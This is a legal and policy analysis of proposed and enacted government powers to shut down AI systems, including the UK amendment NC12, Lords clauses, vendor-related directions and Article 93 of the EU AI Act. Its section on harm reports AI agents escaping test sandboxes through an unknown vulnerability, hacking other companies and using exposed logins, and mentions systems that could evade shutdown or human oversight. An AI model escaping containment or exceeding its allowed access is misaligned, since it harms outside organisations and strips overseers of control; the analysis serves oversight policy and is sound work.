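# Can a Government Backstop Power over AI Be Made Narrow Enough? Arguments, Safeguards and Legal Precedents

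## What a backstop power is and how emergency powers work

A backstop power is a legal power that a government holds in reserve and uses only when ordinary rules and voluntary cooperation have failed. A backstop power over artificial intelligence (AI) would let a minister order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system, or to close the data centre (the building full of computers) where it runs. British ministers already hold reserve powers over energy supply, telecoms networks and failing banks, and in 2026 a group of MPs proposed one for AI. Such a power is difficult to draft because it could also be used to stop a harmless system within hours, so much depends on how Parliament words it and who supervises its use.

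The UK's Pension Schemes Act 2026 contains a recent example of a backstop power. Pension providers had signed the Mansion House Accord, a voluntary agreement to invest savers' money in a wider range of assets, and the Act gave ministers a reserve power to set investment targets in case the providers did not follow through. The trade publication Pensions Expert called this a "backstop power" and quoted the responsible minister describing the government as "just underwriting" the accord. If the providers keep their word, ministers have no reason to use the power, so years of disuse can be a sign that a backstop is working.

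### What a backstop power is not

Routine regulation applies every day to everyone in a class. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, or CSR Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, is an example. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records a minister explaining in committee that larger data centres would have to manage their security risks and report to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Licensing is similar, except that the company needs permission before it starts. An operator could meet all these duties and still host a system that a minister urgently needs to stop.

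A technical off-switch is a control that halts a model or disconnects the machines running it. The owner can use it without any special legal authority, but even a minister with complete legal authority cannot use a switch that has not been installed. The British shutdown amendment, Sobel (2026), *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, provides for a ministerial power to direct a shutdown and, separately, a duty on operators to install the equipment needed to obey.

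The royal prerogative is harder to separate from a backstop power, because ministers have used it in emergencies. It consists of the powers that the Crown, in practice the government, can exercise without Parliament's authority. Two days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, ministers used it to requisition merchant ships, including the liner *Queen Elizabeth 2*. *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice* (Torrance, 2023) sets out its limits. Statute overrides the prerogative wherever the two conflict, and courts can review most uses of it. It also cannot grow. A judge remarked in 1965 that it was "350 years and a civil war too late" for the courts to broaden it.

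The limits of the prerogative are unclear, however. Governments have repeatedly declined to produce a full list of prerogative powers, and in the 1980s the Court of Appeal recognised a power to keep the peace that legal textbooks had barely mentioned. A minister who faced an AI emergency with no statute to use might therefore rely on a power whose limits nobody has written down. A statute would improve on that, because once Parliament has legislated for something the Crown could previously do by prerogative, ministers must stay within the statutory scheme. But some Acts, as Torrance points out, expressly preserve the prerogative alongside the new power. If a narrow AI statute did the same, it could leave ministers a way round its limits.

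A general state of emergency lets ministers make temporary law on almost any subject, whereas a backstop power is enacted in advance and authorises particular orders against particular kinds of target. No government has used Britain's general scheme, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, to make emergency regulations, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026). Governments typically use laws written for one sector instead, such as energy or water. The Cabinet Office favours such laws because Parliament has already examined whether they are proportionate and the people who must obey them know what they contain. Both reasons would also support a dedicated power over AI.

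### From an Act to an order

British emergency powers normally begin with an Act of Parliament, which both Houses debate and can amend. The Act gives a minister the power to make regulations or give directions. Regulations, a type of secondary legislation, are general rules that bind everyone they describe. A direction is a binding order to a named person or company. For example, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reported in August on proposals under which a minister could direct a water company to remove equipment bought from a particular vendor. An Act can also allow regulations to create a power that is then used through a direction. Some of the most important limits may then appear only in the regulations, which Parliament usually cannot amend.

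The Act under which a minister makes regulations, called the parent Act, determines how closely Parliament examines them. A great many instruments receive no parliamentary control at all, according to *Parliamentary control and scrutiny* in Erskine May, the standard manual of parliamentary procedure. For the rest, the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* describes two main routes. About three-quarters of instruments follow the negative procedure, in which the minister signs the regulations and they stand unless either House votes them down, usually within 40 days. About a quarter follow the affirmative procedure and need a vote of approval before they become law.

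Neither route works when regulations must take effect within hours and also need Parliament's consent, so some Acts provide a third. Under the made affirmative procedure, regulations take effect at once but lapse unless Parliament approves them within a set period, usually 28 or 40 days. Ministers used this procedure for England's coronavirus lockdown regulations. Parliamentary approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it is close to automatic once a government with a majority has decided to act. According to the Institute for Government, the Commons last refused an affirmative instrument in 1978 and last voted to annul a negative one in 1979. A direction may not come before Parliament at all unless the parent Act requires the minister to report it.

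Courts can review both forms. In judicial review, a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully. The definition in the court rules, quoted by the publisher Legal Action Group, covers "an enactment" as well as a decision, so a company could challenge the direction it received, the regulations behind it, or both. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* explains that a court will not substitute its own view of the correct decision, and that a public body that loses may be able to make the same decision again lawfully. In a merits appeal, the court or tribunal takes the decision afresh and can replace the minister's decision with its own, but this is available only if Parliament has provided for it.

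### Six ways to narrow a power

A power can be narrow or broad in at least six ways, and a drafter can narrow it in one while leaving it broad in the others. The wordings below are invented.

| Respect | Loose version | Tight version |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger:** the facts that must exist, or that the minister must believe to exist | The minister may act whenever it seems expedient for national security. | The minister may act only if an AI system is disabling an essential service or is about to do so. |
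| **Target:** the person, model, service or building the order can reach | The order may bind any provider of digital services. | The order may bind only the operator of the data centre running that system. |
| **Measure:** what the minister can order | The minister may require any step that seems appropriate. | The minister may disconnect the system, and may close the building only if disconnection fails. |
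| **Purpose:** what the order is for | The order must serve the public interest. | The order must serve only to end the threat that triggered it. |
| **Decision-maker:** who must agree | Any minister may sign, or an official may sign on a minister's behalf. | The Secretary of State must sign, and a judge must approve the order before it takes effect. |
| **Duration:** how long the order or the power lasts | The order continues until the minister withdraws it. | The order ends after 72 hours unless a judge renews it. |

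Small changes of wording matter most in the trigger. A power that applies "if an emergency exists" requires an actual emergency, which a court can check against evidence, while one that applies "if the minister believes that an emergency exists" requires only the belief. The British shutdown amendment falls between the two by requiring "reasonable grounds to believe". The minister can therefore be wrong about the emergency and still act lawfully, provided the belief had a sound basis at the time.

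The pension power shows how far Parliament can push a government to accept tight limits. The House of Lords resisted the power through four exchanges with the Commons and won a concession at almost every stage. By the second round, the minister had agreed that the government could use it only once and only on schemes' main default funds, where savers' money goes if they make no choice of their own (Parallel Parliament, *Pension Schemes Bill*, 2026). The government's amendments also tied the power to the Mansion House Accord and excluded other uses (Westminster Brief, *Pension Schemes Bill*). Under the final text, ministers can direct at most 10% of a default fund, and at most 5% into British assets. They cannot use the power before 2028, it expires in 2032 if they have not used it, and the whole scheme ends in 2035 (Stapleton, *Parliament agrees Pension Schemes Bill paving way for Royal Assent*).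 Lawyers call such an expiry date a sunset clause. By the end, the government itself was describing the power as "capped, time limited, single-use, sunsetted" (quoted in Burness Paull, *Pension Schemes Bill receives Royal Assent*, 2026).

Some of those limits would also suit a power over AI, but others would be dangerous. A ban on using the power before 2028 does little harm when the aim is to shift investment over a decade. A single-use rule would leave the government without the power after the first AI emergency, and a minister might not use it in that emergency in case a worse one followed.

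### Misuse and non-use

A backstop power can fail through misuse or non-use. Misuse means using the power for a purpose, against a target or for a length of time that its justification does not cover. This includes a bad-faith order against a critic, but also an order made in good faith that officials neglect to lift. Non-use means failing to act when action was justified, because the conditions were too strict or the drawbacks of invoking the power were too great.

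Not using a power attracts less attention than using it, since no one receives an order and so no one sues. It can still do great harm, and may lead to a heavier intervention later. The official inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic found that the four governments of the United Kingdom were right to impose a mandatory lockdown in March 2020, but had put themselves in that position by failing to act promptly (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*). The finding concerns the governments' decisions and does not blame a lack of legal power. It suggests that hesitation does not always favour liberty.

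Tightening a power to prevent misuse can also make ministers less likely to use it when it is needed, because they must all meet the same conditions, whatever their motives. If the Act requires proof that a system is already causing serious harm, fewer ministers will be able to invent an emergency, but a minister facing a real one will have to wait for the damage. Requiring a judge's prior approval has a similar effect if the judge needs a day to read the evidence and the minister has to act within an afternoon.

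Some limits on an emergency power slow its use more than others. Conditions that a minister must meet before acting cause delay, while an expiry date or a court hearing the next morning does not, though a wrongful order stays in force until then. A narrower measure can also make a power easier to use. A minister who can only order an entire data centre to close may hold back for fear of disconnecting every other customer in the building. If the minister could isolate one system instead, they could act earlier and harm fewer people.

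### The hospital case and the pretext case

Two invented cases illustrate the problem. In the hospital case, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating other software) is running from a British data centre and spreading through hospital networks. Its American developer says the situation is under control. Payment firms use the same data centre, so closing it would stop card transactions as well as the agent. Officials tell the minister there are six hours to decide.

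Almost every limit in the tight column matters here. If the power can be used only after voluntary cooperation has failed, the six hours could run out before that condition is met, because the developer may be telling the truth. The choice of target matters because the developer is abroad and may ignore a British order, while the data centre is within reach. The choice of measure is critical because of the payment firms. Prior approval by a judge is feasible only if a judge is on call and can decide on incomplete evidence.

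In the pretext case, a lawful AI service is embarrassing the government shortly before an election. A minister declares the service a security threat and orders the company to halt it, although no hospital is in danger and no essential service has failed. A vague trigger would permit the order, particularly if it rested on the minister's own opinion, and a broad purpose such as "the public interest" would make the order hard to challenge.

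The minister needs the service offline only until polling day, so the order will have achieved its purpose even if a court quashes it a month later. Requiring Parliament to approve the order afterwards may not prevent this either. The 28 or 40 days allowed for approval under the made affirmative procedure do not run while Parliament is dissolved, as it is for the last weeks of a general election campaign, so regulations made just before dissolution could stay in force past polling day without MPs' approval.

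A well-drafted power permits action in the hospital case and blocks it in the pretext case. The two may be hard to tell apart on paper, because both ministers will cite security and urgency, and both may say the evidence is too sensitive to publish. Someone other than the minister must be able to check the facts, within six hours in the hospital case and before polling day in the pretext case.

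## The powers over AI that have been proposed or enacted

British law contains no power written for anything like the hospital case. The most direct attempt to create one is NC12, a new clause that the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled to the CSR Bill in 2026. He worked on it with the campaign group ControlAI, which gives its own account in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs added their names: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. The government rejected the idea, but it asked Parliament for other powers that could affect AI companies. The European Union already has the power to take an AI model off the market.

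### What NC12 would let a minister shut down

NC12 would allow ministers to make regulations for what it calls an "AI security or operational emergency". In such an emergency, the Secretary of State could order a whole data centre to shut down, or only an AI system that the centre "used or deployed". The clause provides only that regulations "may confer" this power, so a government could accept the clause and never make the regulations.

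An emergency exists only if the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system caused or contributed to a compromise of the security or operation of a relevant network or information system (broadly, one that an essential service relies on). The minister must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk". The AI system need not have acted on its own, so a criminal gang's use of an AI hacking tool would count, as would an agent that spreads unprompted.

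Sobel defined a catastrophic risk as one with a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to any of three outcomes:

- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services;
- significant degradation of the UK's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities;
- severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This definition sets a lower bar than the word "catastrophic" suggests. It doesn't specify how many people or services "large-scale" means, and the minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the compromise has a reasonable likelihood of contributing to the harm. A failure of the booking systems at a dozen hospitals might qualify. But the compromise must already exist, so a minister who learned that an AI system would attack the hospitals tomorrow could not yet order a shutdown.

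The definition of an AI system does little to limit which systems the power covers. It includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, or how to influence its surroundings. A supermarket's recommendation engine qualifies, as does the most advanced model. The words "used or deployed" limit the power more, because they cover only systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. The clause therefore excludes a model that its developer is still testing in private, even if the model escapes and causes the emergency.

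Although the clause calls these "last-resort powers", it does not require the minister to try anything else first. The minister does not have to ask the developer to stop the system, or switch off the system before closing the whole building. In the hospital case, skipping these steps would save time but could cut off service to every payment firm in the data centre.

### Duties, enforcement and the High Court

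The regulations would have to impose duties on data centres that train, deploy or run AI systems. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment, hold regular emergency exercises and provide a secure channel through which the minister could reach them. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before they could restart. NC12 sets no other limit on how long a shutdown lasts, so its length would depend partly on how quickly the operator finishes that work and on who decides whether it is good enough.

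Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament a written report explaining the order, and try to secure a debate on it in both Houses. The clause does not provide for a vote. It also makes no exception for secret material, which is unusual for a national security power and might make a minister hesitate to use it.

The enforcement provisions are looser than the shutdown power they support. An operator would commit an offence by failing to meet the regulations' requirements, for example by not installing the equipment or not running the exercises. If the minister, or anyone the minister designates, reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence or might be about to, the regulations could allow them to close premises, turn off systems or take other action needed to control the risk from an AI emergency. Only the last of these powers refers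 to an emergency. Read literally, the clause could allow a building to be closed over a missed exercise when no AI system was threatening anyone. A court would probably read the words in light of the clause's purpose, but Sobel could have removed the doubt by requiring an emergency for all three powers.

The High Court's role has a similar gap, because the right to apply to it covers the minister's enforcement powers but not the original direction. When the minister uses the enforcement powers, the operator must receive written notice with reasons and be told that it can apply to the court. The court could then confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation. That is much more than a judge can normally do in judicial review, and closer to a merits appeal. An operator that obeyed a shutdown order at once would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, while one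 that the minister suspected of breaking the rules could seek the fuller remedy.

Ministers would also have to report to Parliament every six months on the possible causes of AI emergencies. The reports would have to cover hostile uses of AI, the ability of autonomous systems to carry out cyber-attacks, and the development of systems that could escape human oversight, including "superintelligent AI". ControlAI suggests that this could be the first legal definition of superintelligence. The phrase has little legal effect, however, because it appears only in the list of subjects for these reports, and a minister could shut down a system without deciding whether it was superintelligent.

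### The version in the House of Lords

The Commons finished work on the Bill on 16 June 2026 without adding NC12. Three amendments went to a vote that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). One of them, NC13, concerned a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, and MPs rejected it by 255 votes to 77.

By late August the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones had tabled a version of NC12 in the Lords, with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding of Winscombe. The text is in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

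The peers kept the definition of catastrophic risk, the seven-day report and the duties on data centres, but their clause also covers any AI system "deployed on a substantial scale", whether or not a data centre deploys it. It adds the category of "AI provider", meaning anyone who deploys such a system. Providers would have to install shutdown equipment and run exercises, as data centres would. In the hospital case, the minister could therefore hold the developer responsible as well as the owner of the building.

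Under the Lords version, a data centre operator or AI provider that failed to meet the requirements could face up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. These penalties would deter a company with staff and offices in Britain much more than one with neither.

The added subsection on penalties also caused a drafting error in the tabled clause. The later subsections kept their old cross-references, so the duty to give notice and reasons, which is the clause's main protection for companies, now applies to "powers under subsection (6)". That subsection contains the prison terms, while the powers to close premises are in subsection (7). The High Court provision has the same error. Parliament could easily correct both.

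Clement-Jones also proposed a more gradual power for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute could set safety standards for certain "frontier" systems, inspect them, and require companies to fix, restrict or suspend any that fell short. It could act before an attack, once a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential activities. Ministers would have to provide for notice, representations and appeals. These steps would protect a company in the pretext case, but they would be hard to complete within six hours.

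Kidron's "red lines" clause, which Clement-Jones and Harding supported, went further still by requiring certain AI services to get the institute's approval before anyone in the UK could use them. Their makers would have to show that the systems could not, among other things, evade shutdown. The clause would create a licensing scheme that applied to every such service, whether or not there was an emergency.

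The government rejected the shutdown clause in September 2026.

### Vendor-related directions

By then ministers had asked for a different power. In August Baroness Lloyd of Effra tabled government amendments to create "vendor-related directions", orders to stop or change the use of a particular supplier's products. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) contains the text as tabled. The amendments do not mention AI, but they cover "goods, services or facilities", which is wide enough to include an AI model. A minister could, for example, order an electricity company to stop using one developer's model to run its network.

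The direction goes to the customer, not the supplier. Regulations must first name the customer or describe its class, and they may include only customers that are subject to the Bill's security regulations, carry on an essential activity in the UK, or supply goods or services that such an activity needs. An activity is essential if the minister considers it essential to the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society, in all or any part of the country.

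The minister must then consider that the customer's use, or potential use, of the supplier's product creates or could create a risk to national security, that the direction is necessary, and that its requirements are proportionate to its aim. These conditions depend on what the minister "considers", whereas NC12 requires reasonable grounds. A risk that "could arise" from a "potential use" is also a much lower threshold than a catastrophe. But every requirement under the amendments must aim to eliminate, reduce or mitigate the risk that justified it, while NC12 states no purpose.

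In a direction, the minister may restrict or ban the use of a product, forbid its installation, or order the customer to remove, disable or modify it. The minister may also regulate how the customer manages its systems, demand information, or require the customer to appoint a security expert. A direction can require action outside the UK, and the supplier may be based anywhere. Each direction must allow a reasonable period for any step it requires, but the amendments set no end date, so a direction lasts until the minister revokes it.

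Much of this could happen in secret. The minister may forbid the customer to reveal that the direction exists, if the minister considers secrecy necessary and proportionate for national security. The minister must consult the customer and the supplier where practicable, but can skip this on national security grounds. The minister can also withhold the reasons for the direction on the same grounds, so a supplier might lose an important customer without learning why.

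The minister must still publish a notice of each direction, with a summary and reasons, but may omit anything that would harm national security or unreasonably damage someone's commercial interests. An annual report to Parliament must give the number of directions and the kinds of services affected, so MPs would at least know how often ministers used the power.

Vendor-related directions would do little in the hospital case, because the hospitals are not using the agent, which entered their networks uninvited, and its developer is the data centre's customer, not its supplier. Clause 43 of the Bill may fit better. It allows directions to deal with national security risks involving a company's own network and information systems, and Lloyd's amendments extended it beyond regulated companies to others that support essential activities. Whether a minister could use it to order a data centre to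 disconnect a customer's AI system would depend on the facts and the final wording.

In the pretext case, the choice of target gives some protection, because the order would not stop the general public from using the embarrassing service. A minister could still order energy companies and hospitals to stop using it, and could try to keep the order quiet.

### The October clause on AI

In August it was unclear how far the Bill covered AI models, and Kidron had tabled an amendment to find out whether its definition of a digital service included generative AI. On 19 October the government tabled a further amendment that addressed AI directly. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

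Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, described a much larger power in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that the government would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. The clause would reach foreign developers through their British customers. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a "critical supplier", the Bill's term for a company on which essential services depend. This could apply even to the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

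The two accounts are compatible. A government that wants to know why a model caused an incident needs access to the company that built it, and most such companies are abroad. Smith opposed the clause and stressed its widest reading, but the objection about scrutiny is reasonable because the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had little time to examine it.

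The powers Smith describes are investigative and would complement a shutdown power more than replace one. They could give officials evidence about a model before an emergency, so that a minister with six hours to decide would not have to rely on the developer's word.

The Bill's ordinary reporting rules would be too slow for that purpose, because the hospital emergency could be over before the first notification is due. Companies would have 24 hours to give a first notification of a serious incident and 72 hours to send a full report, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

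The Bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' amendments on 7 December. The wording of the new powers can still change until the two Houses agree on a text.

### The committee's call for a power to stop

Six days before that Commons debate, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, concluded that Britain's arrangements for AI safety had ten critical gaps. One was the lack of powers to restrict or halt the deployment of an AI system, a gap that *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, discusses under the heading "Power to stop". The committee made recommendations on all ten gaps. Chris Bloore, one of its members, had also signed NC12.

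The committee worried most that the present system depends on goodwill. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. Nothing guarantees that a company will act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The MPs wanted the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to make such decisions.

A power to "restrict or halt deployment" could include limiting who may use a model or withdrawing one feature, whereas NC12 allows only a shutdown. The committee treated weak controls on training and internal use as a separate gap, and noted that AI agents had already broken out of test environments. NC12's definition would not cover an emergency that began with such a breakout if the model was not yet available to the public or to essential services.

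The committee acknowledged that British law is limited because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside the UK's jurisdiction, and because open-weight models are difficult to control after release. A power over British data centres avoids part of the first problem but does much less about the second, since anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it elsewhere.

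### Powers in the United States and the European Union

US legislators Lieu and Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The European Union already has a comparable power in force. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products.

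The Act calls these measures "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, and it covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. The article sets no such condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, which are usually more drastic. These requests must meet only its general requirement of being "necessary and appropriate", though EU law's general requirement of proportionality would still apply.

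Article 93 of the EU AI Act resembles a product-safety power more than an emergency one. The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. Article 93 lets the Commission take a model off the market, but not close the data centre where the model runs.

### The powers compared

None of the powers below sets a fixed expiry date for individual orders or requires a judge to approve them before they take effect. They differ most in their triggers and targets.

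| Power | Trigger | Target | Measure | Purpose | Decision-maker | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NC12** (proposed) | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a compromise posing a "catastrophic risk" | Data centres and the AI systems they deploy | Shutdown | Not stated separately from the emergency | Secretary of State | No fixed end; the operator must complete a review before restarting |
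| **Lords shutdown clause** (rejected by the government) | Much as in NC12 | Data centres and any AI system deployed on a substantial scale | Shutdown | Not stated separately from the emergency | Secretary of State | As in NC12 |
| **AI Security Institute clause** (proposed) | A material risk to essential networks, and failure to meet safety standards | Providers and operators of certain frontier systems | Remedial action, including restriction or suspension | Conformity with safety standards | AI Security Institute | No fixed end |
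| **Vendor-related directions** (as tabled) | The minister considers that using a supplier's product could put national security at risk | Customers that carry on or support essential activities | Banning, restricting, removing, disabling or modifying the product | To eliminate, reduce or mitigate the risk | Secretary of State or Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster | Until the minister revokes the direction |
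| **October AI clause** (as reported) | Use of a model by an essential service or data centre | AI developers, including foreign ones | Inspection and testing, backed by sanctions | To understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats | The government | No limit reported |
| **Article 93, EU AI Act** (in force) | The Commission finds a measure necessary and appropriate | Providers of general-purpose models | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Compliance with the Act and control of systemic risk | European Commission | No fixed end |

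## Whether governments need a power to stop AI systems

The MPs on the business committee want the government to be able to stop a dangerous AI system, but ministers have refused the power that Sobel and the peers proposed. The case for such a power has five premises:

1. An AI system could cause severe harm faster than ordinary regulation can respond.
2. Its developer might not stop it voluntarily.
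3. Ministers' existing powers do not reach the case, or are too slow.
4. Stopping the system in one country would reduce the harm.
5. A power drafted calmly in advance will be better limited than one improvised in a crisis.

If any of the first four is false, the power is unnecessary or useless. The fifth is a reason to create it now rather than wait for an emergency.

### Harm that outruns regulation

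Campaigners rely heavily on incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The best known began at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. It was testing its most powerful models in a "sandbox", a closed environment with just enough internet access to download software tools. The models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They roamed the internet for four days, targeted a customer of another AI company, and used exposed logins to enter at least four other services. This account comes from the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Lieu had recently co-sponsored the US AI Kill Switch Act, so he is not a neutral source.

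Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then reviewed its own cyber-security tests and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. A contractor had mistakenly left the models with an internet connection, so they had not broken out of anything. Meta has also admitted that its agents escaped a test environment, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Breese (2026) noted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October there were reports of agents from American labs attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

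In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet confirmed this, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

One objection is that none of these incidents was a catastrophe. The OpenAI and Anthropic models got into computers they should not have entered, but nobody has reported that a hospital closed or a power station failed as a result. The Labour MP Chris Vince told the Commons in June that the NHS lost more than 11,000 appointments and procedures to cyber-attacks of all kinds last year (Hansard, 2026), and the health service coped without a power to shut down data centres.

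The government does, however, agree with the campaigners about speed. A major incident involving AI agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than the incidents that governments are designed to handle, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The events of 2026 are good evidence that agents can escape and attack outsiders without anyone telling them to, but weaker evidence that such an attack would be severe. The four days in the OpenAI case would have given a minister ample time to sign an order, but only if somebody had raised the alarm. Better incident reporting might have helped more than a shutdown power.

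If harm can come quickly, a minister may need to act before it starts, and the sponsors say their proposals would allow this. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records Sobel telling MPs that his kill switch would also be available "where there is sufficient evidence that things will go wrong". Clement-Jones called his version a "vital safety net" that would halt a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". But NC12 applies only once a compromise exists, and the trigger in the Lords version is much the same. The risk of fast harm therefore supports an earlier trigger than either sponsor drafted.

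### Developers who do not stop

When the Cabinet Office announced its new measures in October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He had no power to enforce this request.

Developers might not always comply. In August more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. They would have had less reason to ask if they expected their employers to slow down unprompted. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he thought AI companies were failing to "act responsibly".

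However, a company whose product was attacking hospitals would have strong commercial and legal reasons to switch it off. After OpenAI's incidents came to light, Anthropic looked for incidents of its own. None of the accounts of the 2026 incidents describes a developer refusing to stop a system that it knew was attacking someone.

But a developer can fail to stop a system without being reckless. In the hospital case, the developer believes it has the situation under control. It may be wrong, or it may be right about its own servers but unaware of a copy that a customer has altered. If a criminal gang is running the system, the developer may not be able to stop it at all. The data centre's owner could stop it, but might hesitate to disconnect a paying customer just because an official phoned. A binding order could give the owner legal cover to do what it was already willing to do.

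This premise is the easiest to accept because it requires only that developers *might* not stop. If they always stop, the power will go unused, as ministers hope the pension power will.

### What ministers can already do

Sobel told MPs that there is "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wrote that Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug", in a post quoted in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

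When the Commons debated NC12 in June, Narayan replied that the power of direction in clause 43 of the CSR Bill already met the need. A direction could require an organisation "to cease using and isolate an AI model". Narayan called the Bill's direction powers "a backstop to an effective cyber-security regime".

This power is wider than NC12 in one respect, because the threat of a compromise is enough. But it fits the hospital case less well. The compromised systems belong to the hospitals, so the minister could direct the hospitals to disconnect. But the data centre's systems may be working as its owner intended, and a court might not accept that they were compromised just because an attack was launched from them. The minister might then have to protect the victims one at a time while the agent kept running. The power is also not available yet, because the Bill has not become law.

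Ministers have other security powers. In the same debate, on the separate subject of foreign-made components, Narayan listed investment screening under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, security requirements for telecoms and data, and the Procurement Act 2023. These help to keep risky owners and suppliers out of important systems, but Parliament did not design them to stop a running AI agent quickly. Britain also has export controls, but these restrict what leaves the country, and most of the leading models come from abroad.

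The Civil Contingencies Act is the best candidate among existing British laws. An AI agent that was disabling hospitals would probably count as an emergency under the Act, and a senior minister can make regulations alone if the normal formalities would cause serious delay. Ministers would therefore not necessarily be helpless, although Sobel is right that Britain has no dedicated power to stop AI systems.

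But they would be badly prepared. Lawyers would have to write the regulations within the six hours, under a scheme that no government has used for this purpose. Even perfect regulations could not provide a secure line to the data centre, or equipment for isolating one customer's machines, if nobody had installed them. NC12 would require both, along with regular exercises. It seems to me useful for this preparation rather than for the legal authority it would add. Parliament could impose the same duties on data centres without giving ministers any new power to order a shutdown.

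Narayan has also argued that one of the threats cannot arise in Britain. At the Labour Party conference he said the country had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a leading language model in Britain. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, but this is not a ban, and a minister could not use the claim to close a data centre. The copyright argument also barely applies to a model trained abroad and run in Britain.

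The United States has already used a power designed for something else to stop AI models. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order was an export control directive, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains, and it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, whom the order did not target.

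### Whether a shutdown in Britain would help

The government gave its main reason for rejecting the shutdown clause in September. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the country "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes this statement and a harsher assessment by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that switching off access in an emergency "will do little to protect you" from superintelligent systems built in America. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island".

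Some objections are also technical. Companies design important online services to survive the loss of a data centre by moving traffic to another region and starting backup systems, so a shutdown might only slow an AI system down. An agent may also have launched jobs, changed records or passed instructions to other software before anyone cut its power, and the effects of those actions can continue without it. *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, from the trade publication A-Team Insight, sets out these problems but accepts that a shutdown could work against a system concentrated in British data centres.

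Whether the objections succeed therefore depends on the emergency:

| Emergency | What a shutdown in Britain would achieve |
|---|---|
| An agent attacks hospitals from one British data centre | It stops the agent's next moves, though jobs already under way may continue |
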